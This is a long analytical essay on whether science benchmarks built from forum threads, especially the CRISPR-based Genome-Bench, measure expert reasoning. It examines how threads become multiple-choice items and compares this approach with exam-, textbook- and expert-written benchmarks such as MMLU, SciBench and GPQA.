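# Whether multiple-choice benchmarks built from practitioner discussions measure expert reasoning in science

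## What the benchmarks claim and what would make a score valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Many benchmarks of scientific ability take their questions from exams, textbooks, or specialists paid to write them. Practitioner-derived benchmarks start from what scientists asked, answered or did in their work. The clearest example is Genome-Bench, a set of 3,332 multiple-choice questions that Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, made from eleven years of posts to a public forum on CRISPR gene editing. They present it as a test of how experts reason. Whether its scores measure expert reasoning is a question of measurement that psychologists also faced with tests of personality and intelligence, long before language models existed.

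One Genome-Bench question still reads like a message to a colleague who has just done the experiment: "did you make any changes to the PAM site on your repair template?" The enzyme Cas9 cuts DNA only beside a short sequence, the PAM. The repair template is a piece of DNA that the researcher supplies for the cell to copy into the cut. If the copied sequence still carries the PAM, Cas9 can cut the edited gene again. On a forum the reply could take any form. The benchmark offers five, which amount to:

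- a. No, the PAM has no bearing on the template.
- b. Yes, a changed PAM helps to stop Cas9 from cutting again.
- c. Yes, Cas9 needs the change to find its target.
- d. Yes, the change makes a rival repair route, non-homologous end joining, more efficient.
- e. No, editing can succeed without it.

A question and its options together make up an item. Option b is the key, the answer scored as correct, and the other four are distractors, which are scored as wrong. A free-response question has no options, so the model must produce the answer itself.

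### The case for practitioner sources

Exams test material that someone has taught. Yin and colleagues argue that, unlike exams, forum threads show scientists asking open-ended and ambiguous questions, proposing competing hypotheses, and settling experimental doubts together, within the constraints of a particular laboratory and what it has already tried. Threads also record people's real misconceptions. The argument is persuasive because practitioners raise questions that an exam writer would seldom think to ask. One Genome-Bench item, for example, is about whether an antibiotic that has gone bad explains a bacterial culture's unexpected behavior.

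This argument is about the source, but it is easily mistaken for a claim about the test. *NanoFlux* (2025), a later paper that uses Genome-Bench as one of its datasets, describes it as a benchmark that "captures authentic expert reasoning". The threads may well contain such reasoning, but whether the items still require it depends on what was kept when the threads were converted into multiple-choice questions.

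Real requests are hard to score, so a benchmark built from them has to give up either the answer key or the questions without a clear answer. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *K-Bench* from 178 opening messages that users had sent to a scientific AI service run by their company, K-Dense. Such messages often specify the goal only in part and typically come without a validated answer; 125 of the 178 came with files attached. Brueckner and colleagues left the requests unchanged and had AI judges grade each result against a rubric, a written list of points, instead of an answer key. Genome-Bench uses multiple-choice items, which need one correct option, so Yin and colleagues discarded questions that the forum had left without a clear answer. Some of those were presumably the questions the experts had to think hardest about.

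### What expert reasoning involves

In laboratory science, expert reasoning covers framing a problem, asking for missing facts, weighing possible causes, choosing the next test, and revising after a result. Research on problem-solving supports roughly this list. The framework in *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* divides expert work in science and engineering into planning, execution and reflection, each with its own decisions. For example, experts in the planning stage decide which knowledge is relevant to the problem and which assumptions would make it tractable.

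Revising after a result begins with noticing that something is wrong. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* compared experts with novices and found that the experts voiced more confusion while checking their work, because they had spotted results that did not fit. One expert questioned the goal itself, pointing out that the highest flow rate of water might not suit a cactus. The novices' doubts came mainly from not understanding the task. Experts also search for information more broadly and deeply, and are less prone to confirmation bias, according to research cited in *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving*, though that research extends well beyond laboratory science.

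*Investigating Planning and Non-Targeted Exploration in PIAAC 2012* distinguishes static problems, in which the solver has all the relevant information at the outset, from dynamic ones, in which the solver must interact with the situation to get it. Troubleshooting a failed experiment is dynamic. The PAM item is static, even if the conversation behind it was not, because someone else has framed the problem and listed the candidate answers, and the solver gets no new results that could change a first guess. The item therefore tests knowledge and some weighing of alternatives. A score on such items might still indicate abilities they don't test directly, much as a vocabulary test can indicate how well someone reads, but that would need evidence.

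### Construct validity, predictive validity and the four links

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Predictive validity is the degree to which its scores predict performance on the real work. Scholars disagree about whether predictive validity is part of construct validity, but it is useful to distinguish them for tests of scientific expertise. A test might predict success in laboratory work without requiring any expert reasoning, because general ability helps with both. Another test might require expert reasoning and still predict poorly, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing the work and seldom write down.

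Both kinds of validity depend on what is claimed from a test score. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) attach validity to a claim together with its evidence. Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra questions goes slightly beyond that evidence. The claim that it has reached human-expert mathematical reasoning goes far beyond it, and the wider the gap, the more evidence the claim needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy guide to the same framework, reduces it to three questions: what does someone claim, what did they test, and what evidence connects the two? For Genome-Bench, a count of correct answers is nearly enough to support "this model picks the key on most CRISPR forum items", but "this model reasons like a CRISPR expert" needs much more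 evidence.

A benchmark built from forum threads must meet four conditions to support that second claim and any practical use of its score. The questions must represent the work, the answers marked correct must be right, choosing them must require expert reasoning, and the score must predict performance.

Even a large collection of real forum questions can be an unrepresentative sample of scientific work, so a benchmark can be skewed before anyone writes an item. People post when they are stuck and willing to say so in public. Problems that a colleague at the next bench solves in a minute don't get posted, and neither does most tacit knowledge.

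The answer key may also be unreliable, because a forum reply is one person's advice and perhaps sound only for the setup that the questioner described. Even in the PAM item, option e has some merit, since an edit that itself destroys Cas9's target sequence may need no separate change to the PAM. When a distractor is defensible, a model that chooses it for a sound reason missing from the key is still marked wrong.

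A model may also choose the right answer without doing the reasoning, either by recalling the fact or by using only the wording of the options. Discussing FrontierMath, a set of new and very hard mathematics problems, Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that a problem that requires deep insight from people may not require it from a model, however capable the model is. The PAM item is a small example. After training on Genome-Bench questions, the open model Qwen2.5-7B correctly chose option b, with the explanation that researchers typically do not modify the PAM on the template.

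Of the four links, prediction is the one researchers can test most directly, by comparing scores with results, for instance from laboratory trials. If scores did predict results, a laboratory could use them to choose a model without knowing how the model arrives at its answers. But the claim about expert reasoning would still depend on the other three links. Likewise, a flawless answer key and a representative set of items would not show that the score predicts anything.

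### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers in general handle these matters. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences by keyword, which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 specialist reviewers kept 445 of the remaining 522. For each paper, a reviewer recorded the ability the benchmark makers wanted to measure, the task and metric they chose, and the claims they drew from the results.

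Bean and colleagues give no single rate at which ability, task and metric came apart, though they found a weakness in at least one area in nearly every paper. The separate figures are more informative:

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Items taken only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
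| Exact matching as at least part of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Even the first row flatters the field, because close to half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is contested.

In the published codebook, reviewers judged a paper's claims consistent with the scope of its own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. Benchmark makers therefore seldom claim more than their definitions cover; more often, the weak point is whether the task matches the definition. Only 23 entries, about one in twenty of the total, record an actual comparison of results with a more realistic setting, which is the closest the review comes to evidence of predictive validity. The headline figure for such comparisons is 31.2% because it also counts 119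 entries for benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves.

These numbers are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and agreement on the 46 papers that two people reviewed was moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The search also covered only conference papers through 2024, so it misses Genome-Bench and many tests from companies and specialist scientific journals.

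Bean and colleagues recommend that makers:

- define the ability;
- keep other abilities out of the score;
- choose items that represent the task;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for contamination, meaning the presence of test questions, or the text behind them, in a model's training data;
- compare models with proper statistics;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the test's validity openly.

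Contamination deserves particular attention in a test made from a public forum, because the model's training data may include the original thread and its answer. Checking individual items deserves the same attention, and Bean and colleagues urge it especially for large or automatically generated sets.

They work through one example, GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. They conclude that it is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that readers need more clarity when the interpretation extends to "logical reasoning". Readers may be tempted to extend Genome-Bench results in a similar way, from questions on a CRISPR forum to scientific reasoning in general.

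Showing that a benchmark's scores agree with scores on other reasoning tests is weak support for that stretch. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as they agreed with one another. On individual items, one underlying ability predicted the models' answers about as well as two separate ones.

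Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The clearest divide was between free-response tests graded by another model and all other tests. Multiple-choice tests and free-response tests graded by exact match did not separate cleanly. Desai and colleagues did not control for the general ability that raises a strong model's scores on every test, so reasoning and knowledge may still differ once that ability is accounted for. But a high correlation with existing "reasoning" benchmarks cannot show whether a new benchmark measures reasoning or knowledge.

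Better evidence has to come from outside those tests. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, usefully sorts evaluations into four levels. Multiple-choice questions give a quick estimate of how broad a model's knowledge is. Open-response questions require the model to write an answer or working code. In lab-style experiments, a specialist works on a real research problem with the model while a proctor guides the session, for perhaps 4 to 12 hours per attempt. In field-style experiments, software analyses thousands of exchanges between researchers and models during ordinary work. These experiments cover many more exchanges but miss the fine detail that a proctor can collect.

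Cappello and colleagues hold that multiple-choice tests inherently cannot assess the depth of reasoning and the iterative problem-solving that research requires. That seems too strong as a principle, and elsewhere in the same paper they credit such tests with measuring reasoning "in structured formats". Comparing results across the levels of their scheme would show how far a choice among five options can stand in for the rest. The scheme also distinguishes where a question comes from and how a model has to answer it, which the case for practitioner sources tends to merge. Genome-Bench, for example, draws its material from the field but tests models at the multiple-choice level.

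## How forum threads are turned into test questions

Genome-Bench is built from the archive of a mailing list, a public Google group called "Genome Engineering using CRISPR/Cas Systems". Feng Zhang's laboratory at the Broad Institute, a center of early CRISPR research, opened the group in 2013, and scientists anywhere could ask there about gene-editing tools and laboratory practice. In *Genome-Bench*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they turned its archive of about 4,000 threads into a test. The supplement to *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* (2025), a paper about an AI assistant by an overlapping team, gives more exact figures for the same archive: 3,843 threads, 12,231 emails and 6,914 members.

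The threads averaged about three emails each, so long exchanges in which people debated rival hypotheses must have been a minority, though the case for using forum sources depends on them. Many threads may have contained little more than a question, a reply and a thank-you.

### Extracting a question and an answer

The makers exported the archive and used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to turn each thread into question-and-answer pairs. Each pair has a context field for details such as the experimental conditions and what the questioner had already tried. This field is the main way the pipeline preserves the circumstances of a question. But the format has no field for the order in which people found things out, which matters a good deal in troubleshooting.

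In a thread from November 2014, *lentiCRISPRv2 digestion*, for example, DHC (2014) could not get an enzyme to cut lentiCRISPRv2, a plasmid (a ring of DNA) used to carry the CRISPR components into cells. Reactions of thirty minutes, one hour and nine hours all failed to produce the expected fragment. The first person to reply, six days later, asked which enzyme and buffer DHC was using and suggested another protocol. Then Neville Sanjana, one of the plasmid's developers, wrote that the enzyme needs a chemical called DTT and that an old version of the protocol was still circulating. An employee of Addgene, the repository that distributes the plasmid, confirmed that search engines had kept finding the old file, which left out the DTT. Two other users then reported that their cloning worked but produced only about ten bacterial colonies per plate, and Sanjana recommended different cells.

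"Include DTT" would make a good extracted answer and would preserve the biochemistry. But the question-and-answer pair would omit that the mistake came from an obsolete document anyone could have found, and that a new problem came up once the first seemed settled. DHC never reported whether the DTT helped, so the answer, though probably right, rests on the standing of the person who gave it.

One thread can yield more than one question-answer pair. The supplement to *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* includes two from a single discussion of cell sorting. The first question is why it is important to maintain coverage, roughly the number of cells that carry each guide in a library. The second is whether to worry about how few cells come out of the sorting machine. The two answers are identical and mostly cover what numbers to maintain, so they give little explanation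 of why coverage matters.

Pairs like these are not independent samples of what experts know. If one question goes into the training set and the other into the test set, a model can learn the answer to the second from the first. Yin and colleagues removed near-identical questions with string matching and manual checks, but these two questions share hardly any wording. The researchers mention no rule for keeping all the questions from one thread in the same set.

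### Rewriting the question

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then merges the context and the question into one fluent question that a reader can understand without the thread. Its instructions are to preserve all factual information and drop traces of the forum such as "Person A". The paper's worked example is about an antibiotic and takes a little background to follow.

To copy a plasmid, researchers put it into bacteria and grow them with an antibiotic such as ampicillin or its close relative carbenicillin. The plasmid carries a resistance gene, so only bacteria that have taken it up should survive. Someone on the forum had trouble at this stage after inserting the sequence for a guide RNA (gRNA), the molecule that directs Cas9 to its target, into a plasmid. Someone else asked, "Is it possible your Amp/Carbenicillin has gone bad?" GPT-4o rewrote this as a question about whether "the issue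 with your lentiCrispr v2 growth after cloning the gRNA" could be due to the antibiotic going bad.

The rewritten question names the plasmid and the stage of the experiment, but it doesn't say what the growth "issue" was, and the right answer depends on that. A weakened antibiotic kills fewer bacteria, so it could explain growth where there should be none, or a thick culture that contains little plasmid. It is a poor explanation for bacteria that fail to grow.

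Both problems appear on the forum. Simon (2015), in *Stbl3 transformants did not grow in LB broth, any suggestion?*, had inserted guides into the same plasmid, and the bacteria grew on plates with ampicillin but not in broth, even at half the dose. CB (2017), in *Low yield for lentiSAMv2 and lentiMPHv2 plasmid prep?*, had cloudy broth but a poor yield of two other plasmids. GPT-4o's question would describe Simon's problem almost perfectly, and in that case the answer should be no. In CB's case, a weak antibiotic would at least be worth checking, although CB was getting high yields from other plasmids.

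The item also changes who has to answer. The word "your" suggests that a helper had thought of a possible cause and was asking the experimenter to check it. The PAM item, which asks "did you make any changes", looks like another case. Only the experimenter could answer either question literally, because the answer is a fact about one laboratory. The expert's contribution was to come up with the question, but the item already includes it, so the model doesn't have to.

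Most of the paper's ten sample items keep the viewpoint of the person seeking help, and some keep a lot of detail. In one, the questioner's cells are already resistant to two antibiotics, the vectors for the next step carry resistance to one of the same two, and the questioner asks which marker to use instead.

### Writing the options

GPT-4o next receives the question and the expert's answer and writes five candidate answers, one true and four false. The prompt specifies that the false answers should be credible but definitely wrong, the sort that a non-expert or a confused model might choose. Yin and colleagues suggest that if the expert blamed a failed transfection (the step that gets DNA into cells) on the plasmid's large size, the false answers might be that a reagent was at fault or that size doesn't matter. The makers mark the candidate that matches the expert's answer as the key and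 shuffle the options so that their order doesn't reveal it, although the wording of the options could still reveal the key.

This step wastes the real misconceptions in the threads. GPT-4o writes the distractors from the question and the correct answer, predicting what a confused person would believe. People's mistakes and failed fixes from the thread enter the item only if the context field happens to mention them.

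Converting a thread into a question-answer pair also removes disagreement. Each pair has one answer, so if two people proposed different causes, one becomes the correct answer and the other is dropped. The dropped cause could even return as a distractor, since a cause that a second expert took seriously makes a plausible wrong answer. The conversion removes uncertainty too. A sensible reply to the ampicillin question might be "possibly, try a fresh batch and plate some cells without the plasmid as a control", but advice to run a test fits poorly in a format that needs one correct statement and four incorrect ones.

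The makers store the expert's explanation with the answer key, so the dataset contains expert reasoning in a fairly direct sense. The instructions also tell a model under test to write its own explanation before choosing a letter, but the score depends only on the letter.

### What the filters remove

When a question had come up several times over the years, the makers kept one copy. That is reasonable for a test, but it means that a common problem counts no more than a rare one. Human inspectors also removed off-topic posts, requests for collaborators and questions about websites that were down, along with vague pleas such as "Can someone please give suggestions what could be going wrong?" Removing the vague pleas is a loss, because someone who writes one has a real problem but has not yet managed to frame it. Helping them would start with asking what they had done and seen.

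The filter for unanswered questions has the largest bearing on expert reasoning. The makers used it to discard more than 180 question-answer pairs in which the answer was empty, merely a confirmation, or a phrase such as "no response". They considered these pairs uninformative because nobody had resolved the questions. Unsolved problems may be more common than a comparison with the 3,332 surviving items suggests, because the filter covered only pairs that GPT-4 Turbo had already extracted, and a thread that drew no reply may never have produced one.

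Unanswered posts are now common on the Google Groups forum *Genome Engineering using CRISPR/Cas Systems*. Of the 30 conversations from 2025 on its front page, not counting a pinned announcement, 22 have only one participant. That count includes spam and course advertisements, and the forum was much livelier in its early years, so the share can't be applied to 2014. It does suggest that questions go unanswered more often than the 180 discarded pairs would indicate.

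The filter also checks for a clear answer, but not whether that answer solved the problem. In the thread about bacteria that would not grow in broth, a second user asked whether the positive control had grown and whether the plates had the same dose of ampicillin. Simon answered only the part about the plates. A third user, Le Cong (also the name of one of the makers of Genome-Bench), then pointed out that the plasmid is large and the strain slow-growing, and suggested waiting 18 to 20 hours. This advice is clear and sensible and would be easy to turn into a test question, but Simon replied that they had already waited more than 30 hours without any change and might have to start the cloning over.

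A person reading the whole thread would see an unsolved problem with one explanation ruled out, but "wait longer" is an acceptable answer under the filter's stated criteria. The rule against answers that merely confirm something could also discard a questioner's report that the advice worked, which is the best evidence a forum can offer.

The filters let through some items they might have been expected to catch, and these items hardly test reasoning. One sample item asks which genes from other species could give people superhuman abilities, and the keyed answer is spider genes. Another asks for help with a tool that "you shared with me", without naming it. A third asks for the sequence of a plasmid, and the keyed answer begins "Here you go!" and gives a web address. In June 2025 a forum user reported that the site could not be reached.

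The makers divided the 3,332 items that remained into 2,671 for training and 661 for testing.

### Who replied, and when

The people who answered questions were often the people who had made the tools. Sanjana, who corrected the DTT protocol, also checked the poster's two short DNA sequences in *Problems with Lenti Crispr cloning and question re* (Lazarski, 2014), found them correct and advised trying again. Julia Joung answered a request for a working protocol in *How to clone the gRNA in LentiCRISPR V2 (Addgene #52961)?* (Fetta, 2020) with one that she and her colleagues had published. She was still answering questions in 2025, and she appears in three of the eight recent conversations on the forum's front page that have more than one participant.

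Better-informed replies to questions about those particular plasmids and libraries would be hard to find. But their point of view is narrow, because much forum advice reflects one laboratory's experience with its own products. Sanjana, for example, recommended certain cells because they performed better "in our hands". The CRISPR-GPT supplement states that community engagement and peer review make the material more reliable, but with about three emails per thread, most replies can't have had much review.

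Most of the material is also old. The supplement lists nearly 3,000 emails in 2014 and more than 2,000 in each of the next two years, which together make up over half the archive. Laboratories were then learning to clone guides and knock out genes with Cas9, many of them using plasmids and guide libraries from the Zhang laboratory. Four of the ten sample items are about those products. Prime editing, which rewrites DNA without cutting both strands, was introduced in 2019, after the forum's busiest years. The forum's front page shows no reply to an August 2025 post asking whether anyone had got it to work.

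A specialist who trained recently might do worse on such a test than one who was working in a lab in 2015, without being any worse at reasoning. The same could be true of models, depending on how much of their training text comes from around that time.

### Categories and difficulty labels

Yin and colleagues gave each test item two labels, so that they could break the scores down. The first is one of seven categories:

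- validation, troubleshooting and optimization;
- cloning and plasmid construction;
- choice of gene-editing enzyme;
- guide RNA design;
- screening and library work;
- delivery methods;
- practical laboratory logistics.

A script assigned each question to a category by searching its text for keywords and phrases. A mention of controls or replicates, for example, put a question in the first category, and fallback rules handled questions that matched no category well. This is adequate for sorting by topic, but it doesn't reliably identify the skill a question tests, since a question can mention controls without requiring troubleshooting.

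The second label is difficulty, which has three levels defined by the thinking a question requires. Easy questions need recall or a standard procedure, Medium ones need some inference or troubleshooting, and Hard ones need deep expertise, critical thinking about unusual situations or new experimental designs. However, the script again assigned the label based on wording, using keywords, the length of the question, conditional clauses such as "if...then", and phrases that signal a hypothesis, such as "could it be that".

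These features are only loosely related to how hard a question is for an expert. A specialist may need an afternoon to answer a short question about why a culture failed, while every graduate student in the field may know the answer to a long conditional one. The pipeline also adds context to the question, so an item that supplies more of the relevant facts is longer and may count as harder, although those facts might make it easier. GPT-4o wrote the final sentences, so the script partly measured GPT-4o's style. The ampicillin question is phrased as a hypothesis ("could the issue ... be due to"), but a microbiologist who knew the symptom could answer it in a few seconds.

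The difficulty labels reflect some real difference between items, since commercial models did well on Easy items and their accuracy fell sharply on Hard ones, especially for smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini. This may be because Hard items require deeper reasoning, or because long, conditional questions are more often muddled or have a disputable answer key. Results from human experts could help to separate these explanations, but the specialists whom Yin and colleagues recruited answered only Medium and Hard items, so it is unknown whether they would have found the Easy ones easier.

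### Forum questions without answer options

Much of the information loss in the Genome-Bench pipeline happens because every item needs one correct option among five. Two other projects that drew on forums did not use answer options, and each had a different problem.

*An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (Muneeb and Ascher, 2026) describes BioStarsGPT, a model trained on BioStars, a forum for people who analyse biological data. Muneeb and Ascher collected 90,734 questions from 15 years and kept the 45,367 that had at least one reply and passed other quality checks. Google's Gemini then turned each post into free-text questions and answers, some about general background and others about tools and parameters. After further filtering, they had 154,282 pairs and reserved 100 for testing. They also kept questions from the same post together in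 either the training set or the test set, a safeguard that Genome-Bench seems to lack.

A free-text answer can include a command, an explanation or a warning, and a model can't pick it from a list. But somebody has to decide whether the answer is right. Muneeb and Ascher relied mainly on 14 automatic measures, most of which compare a model's answer with the reference text. Training raised the open model Qwen2.5-7B's score on one measure of shared words from 0.26 to 0.44. On a measure of whether one text logically supports the other, the trained model scored 0.18, against 0.49 for the best untrained model. Its answers had evidently become more like the reference answers in wording, but not necessarily more correct.

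Gemini 2.5, by far the largest model compared, came last on nearly all the measures of wording, even though a version of Gemini had written the reference answers. Muneeb and Ascher attributed its low scores on a companion dataset to excessive detail, which is not obviously a fault in an answer to a scientist.

In a human check of the content of 15 BioStarsGPT answers, six were accurate, seven were partly correct, one was wrong, and one could not be verified. Gemini judged the answers to a larger set of 142 questions, rating 84 (59%) as conceptually sound but in need of technical refinement and the rest as incorrect or irrelevant. The 59% is therefore one model's rating of another's answers, and it counts answers that a user would still have had to fix.

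*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects the kind of questions that Genome-Bench discards. It consists of 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The initial pool was about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites. To qualify, a question had to be at least two years old, have no answers at all, and have enough views and votes to show that people cared about it. These rules left 33,916 questions.

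Language models then screened the remaining questions. GPT-4o attempted each one, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, judged whether the question was well defined, solvable in principle and objective. It also estimated how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be correct and how likely an expert was to solve the question. The screening left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final set. An actual attempt at a question is a better basis for judging difficulty than sentence structure, but expert solvability is still a model's estimate. On average, that estimate fell from 77.8% before the screening to 32.2% after it.

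UQ has no answer key because nobody had answered its questions. Nie and colleagues use models as validators, mainly to rule out wrong answers before people check the rest on a public website. In 2025 the best model passed this automatic stage on 15% of the questions, and human checkers had confirmed only some of those answers as correct. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the validators are often wrong, so the pass rate does not measure accuracy. Scoring is also slow because it depends on volunteers who can judge answers to previously unanswered questions.

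UQ is not a substitute for a test of laboratory reasoning either. Its largest group of questions comes from Stack Exchange's science sites, but these include mathematics and statistics, and other questions ask for things like the title of a half-remembered science fiction novel. UQ also requires questions to be well defined and objective, which excludes much of what people ask on a CRISPR forum. Simon's question about the culture would not have qualified because it had already received an answer, even though the answer had not worked.

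## How exams, textbooks and commissioned experts supply questions

Most science benchmarks avoid UQ's problem by starting from questions that already have answers. Exam boards and textbook authors publish their answers, and a specialist paid to write a question supplies the answer too. These writers know the answer before they ask, whereas a scientist who posts a question on a forum usually doesn't. The benchmarks differ in where the questions come from, who sets the answer key, who writes the distractors and who checks the result.

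### Exams

MMLU, for years the standard general test of language models, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). These included practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination and the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, as well as questions written for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. The original writers therefore supplied the correct answers and usually the wrong options too. This can help, because people who teach a subject know which mistakes students make. But free practice questions are not the official exam, and their answers are only as reliable as the site that posted them. The questions were also on the open web before the benchmark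 existed, so a model may have been trained on many of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy on MMLU at about 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score of real candidates where they could (around 87% for the medical licensing exam) and an educated guess elsewhere. A candidate at that level is an excellent student but may have little professional experience. Fodor cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, academics and industry professionals, most of whom found it hard to relate benchmark questions to real tasks. One interviewee complained that MMLU was full of irrelevant or wrong questions.

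Official exams can give a much better answer key. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi et al., 2026) uses thirteen science olympiads, contests for school students whose organizers publish the problems, worked solutions and marking schemes. Software converted the documents into a form that models can read, and former olympiad medallists checked the text, figures, answers and point totals. Most of the questions are free-response, so they needed no distractors. The exception is the international biology paper, which has a fixed key.

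The marking schemes give credit for steps, so an answer with a wrong final value can earn points for a correct setup, and one that looks right can earn few if the derivation doesn't support it. A language model does most of the grading. On the 2025 international physics and chemistry papers, two Gemini models graded answers from five models, and their totals for each were within one point of the total the medallists gave.

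Models now do extremely well on these olympiad papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the 2025 physics theory paper, where the best human contestant scored 29.2, and seven models beat the human winner in biology. But in biology, models earned 91.4% of the points in biochemistry and 64.3% in interpreting experimental data, which is closer to a laboratory scientist's daily work. ScienceArena leaves out the olympiads' practical exams because they require apparatus.

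A new exam stays free of contamination only briefly. Zhao and colleagues identify only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they can treat as released before the exams it took. It came out in June 2025, a month before the physics and chemistry contests, and scored just above the gold-medal mark in both.

### Textbooks and mixed collections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) built *SciBench* from 869 problems in ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. They looked for problems that were not readily available online as text, and added 103 problems from university exams that they kept closed. In a typical textbook problem, the model has to calculate the ratio of the energy that a body at 298 kelvin gives off at wavelengths of 450 and 700 nanometers, without answer options. The key is the book's answer, 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. Human checkers confirmed that the formulas displayed correctly,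 but the researchers relied on the textbooks for correct answers, which is reasonable for books that thousands of students have worked through.

The best setup tested solved 43.22% of the text-only problems, so the test was hard for models of the time. The difficulty lies mostly in choosing the right equation and calculating correctly. Each problem supplies every quantity needed, and the solver doesn't have to work out what has gone wrong.

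*SciKnowEval* resembles Genome-Bench more closely, because language models wrote many of its questions. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) assembled its 70,203 questions in three ways. Models wrote new questions from research papers and textbooks, models reworded questions from older benchmarks, and templates turned entries in scientific databases into questions. (The count depends on the version, and *HiSciBench* (2025) gives 28,392.) The answer to each new question had to appear explicitly in the source passage. A model checked this by answering the question with the passage available.

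This rule makes the answer key easy to trace, but it favors questions that a reader can answer by finding a sentence. Feng and colleagues classify 56% of the questions as tests of memory and 12% as tests of reasoning. Two specialists judged the quality of about 5% of the generated questions, and a model used the faults they found to screen the rest. This screening easily catches recurring faults but is probably less reliable for mistakes specific to one question, such as a misread result.

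*MMLU-Pro* gives the clearest evidence of what happens when a language model writes distractors. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) started with MMLU and dropped 5,886 questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly. They then added problems from SciBench, a set of theorem questions and a website of worked science problems. For the theorem and website problems, GPT-4 Turbo extracted a short answer from the solution and wrote three distractors. The model then wrote six more distractors for questions from all the sources, to bring them up to ten options.

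Specialists reviewed the result, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag distractors that might be correct. They confirmed and removed 2,266 such options, most of them generated distractors. They also found 844 wrong answer keys and 1,263 unusable questions, such as those that needed a missing figure. The finished set has 12,032 questions, so correct distractors were not rare. The Genome-Bench pipeline also used a language model to write distractors, but it seems to have had no comparable check for correct ones.

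*SuperGPQA* (2025), by a team from the research group M-A-P and the technology company ByteDance, presents a benchmark of 26,529 questions across 285 graduate disciplines. The team first let students find the source material, but experts judged much of it too easy or unreliable, so the team had people who had or were pursuing a PhD choose the sources instead. Students at leading Chinese universities then turned the problems into multiple-choice items with nearly ten options on average. Even strong language models struggled to write suitable wrong options for some types of question, and the students were poor judges of what the models produced.

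Some annotators had confirmed their answers on exercise websites that contained many errors. Leading models often gave the same wrong answers with the same wrong working, evidently because they had learned them from those sites. The team therefore flagged any question on which several strong models chose the same "wrong" option, since either the answer key was wrong or the models had memorized a bad solution. Experts reworked the flagged questions with full web access, spending more than 30 minutes on each.

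### GPQA and its score history

For GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions instead of taking them from existing material. Each has one correct answer and three wrong ones. Other specialists answering questions in their own field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access got 34%, only a little above the 25% expected from guessing, which is why the makers called the questions "Google-proof".

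The comparison is a strength because it shows that a clever outsider can't simply look up the answers. It doesn't show whether the outsider lacks reasoning or knowledge, since someone who has never studied quantum mechanics fails for both reasons. The answer key is also open to dispute. Specialists chose another option about a third of the time, and *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports an estimated objectivity of 74% for the questions, based on the experts' assessments.

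Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the high-quality, expert-consensus part. On these harder questions, experts did about four times as well as non-experts, compared with twice as well on the easier ones. Yet the early models that Rein and colleagues tested scored about the same on both sets. Fodor concludes that the models probably answered differently from people, perhaps by using superficial shortcuts.

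The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Part of the contrast in human scores follows from the selection, because experts will naturally do well on a subset chosen for agreement among experts. The models' answers were not used to choose the subset, so there was less reason for their scores to change. Still, the result means that a question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model, and Genome-Bench's difficulty labels depend on a much closer link between the two.

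Scores have since risen almost to the maximum. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% in November 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, against an expert baseline of 70%. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, the documentation for a public version of the test, lists a December 2025 run in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9%. GPT-5.1 scored only 65.2% in the same run, but it finished in about two minutes while Gemini took 70, so the two probably did very different amounts of reasoning.

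By September 2026, the independent tester Vals AI listed three models at about 95% in *GPQA Diamond* and had stopped running the benchmark on new releases. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is now 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, which missed about seven questions. The answer key may be wrong for some of those.

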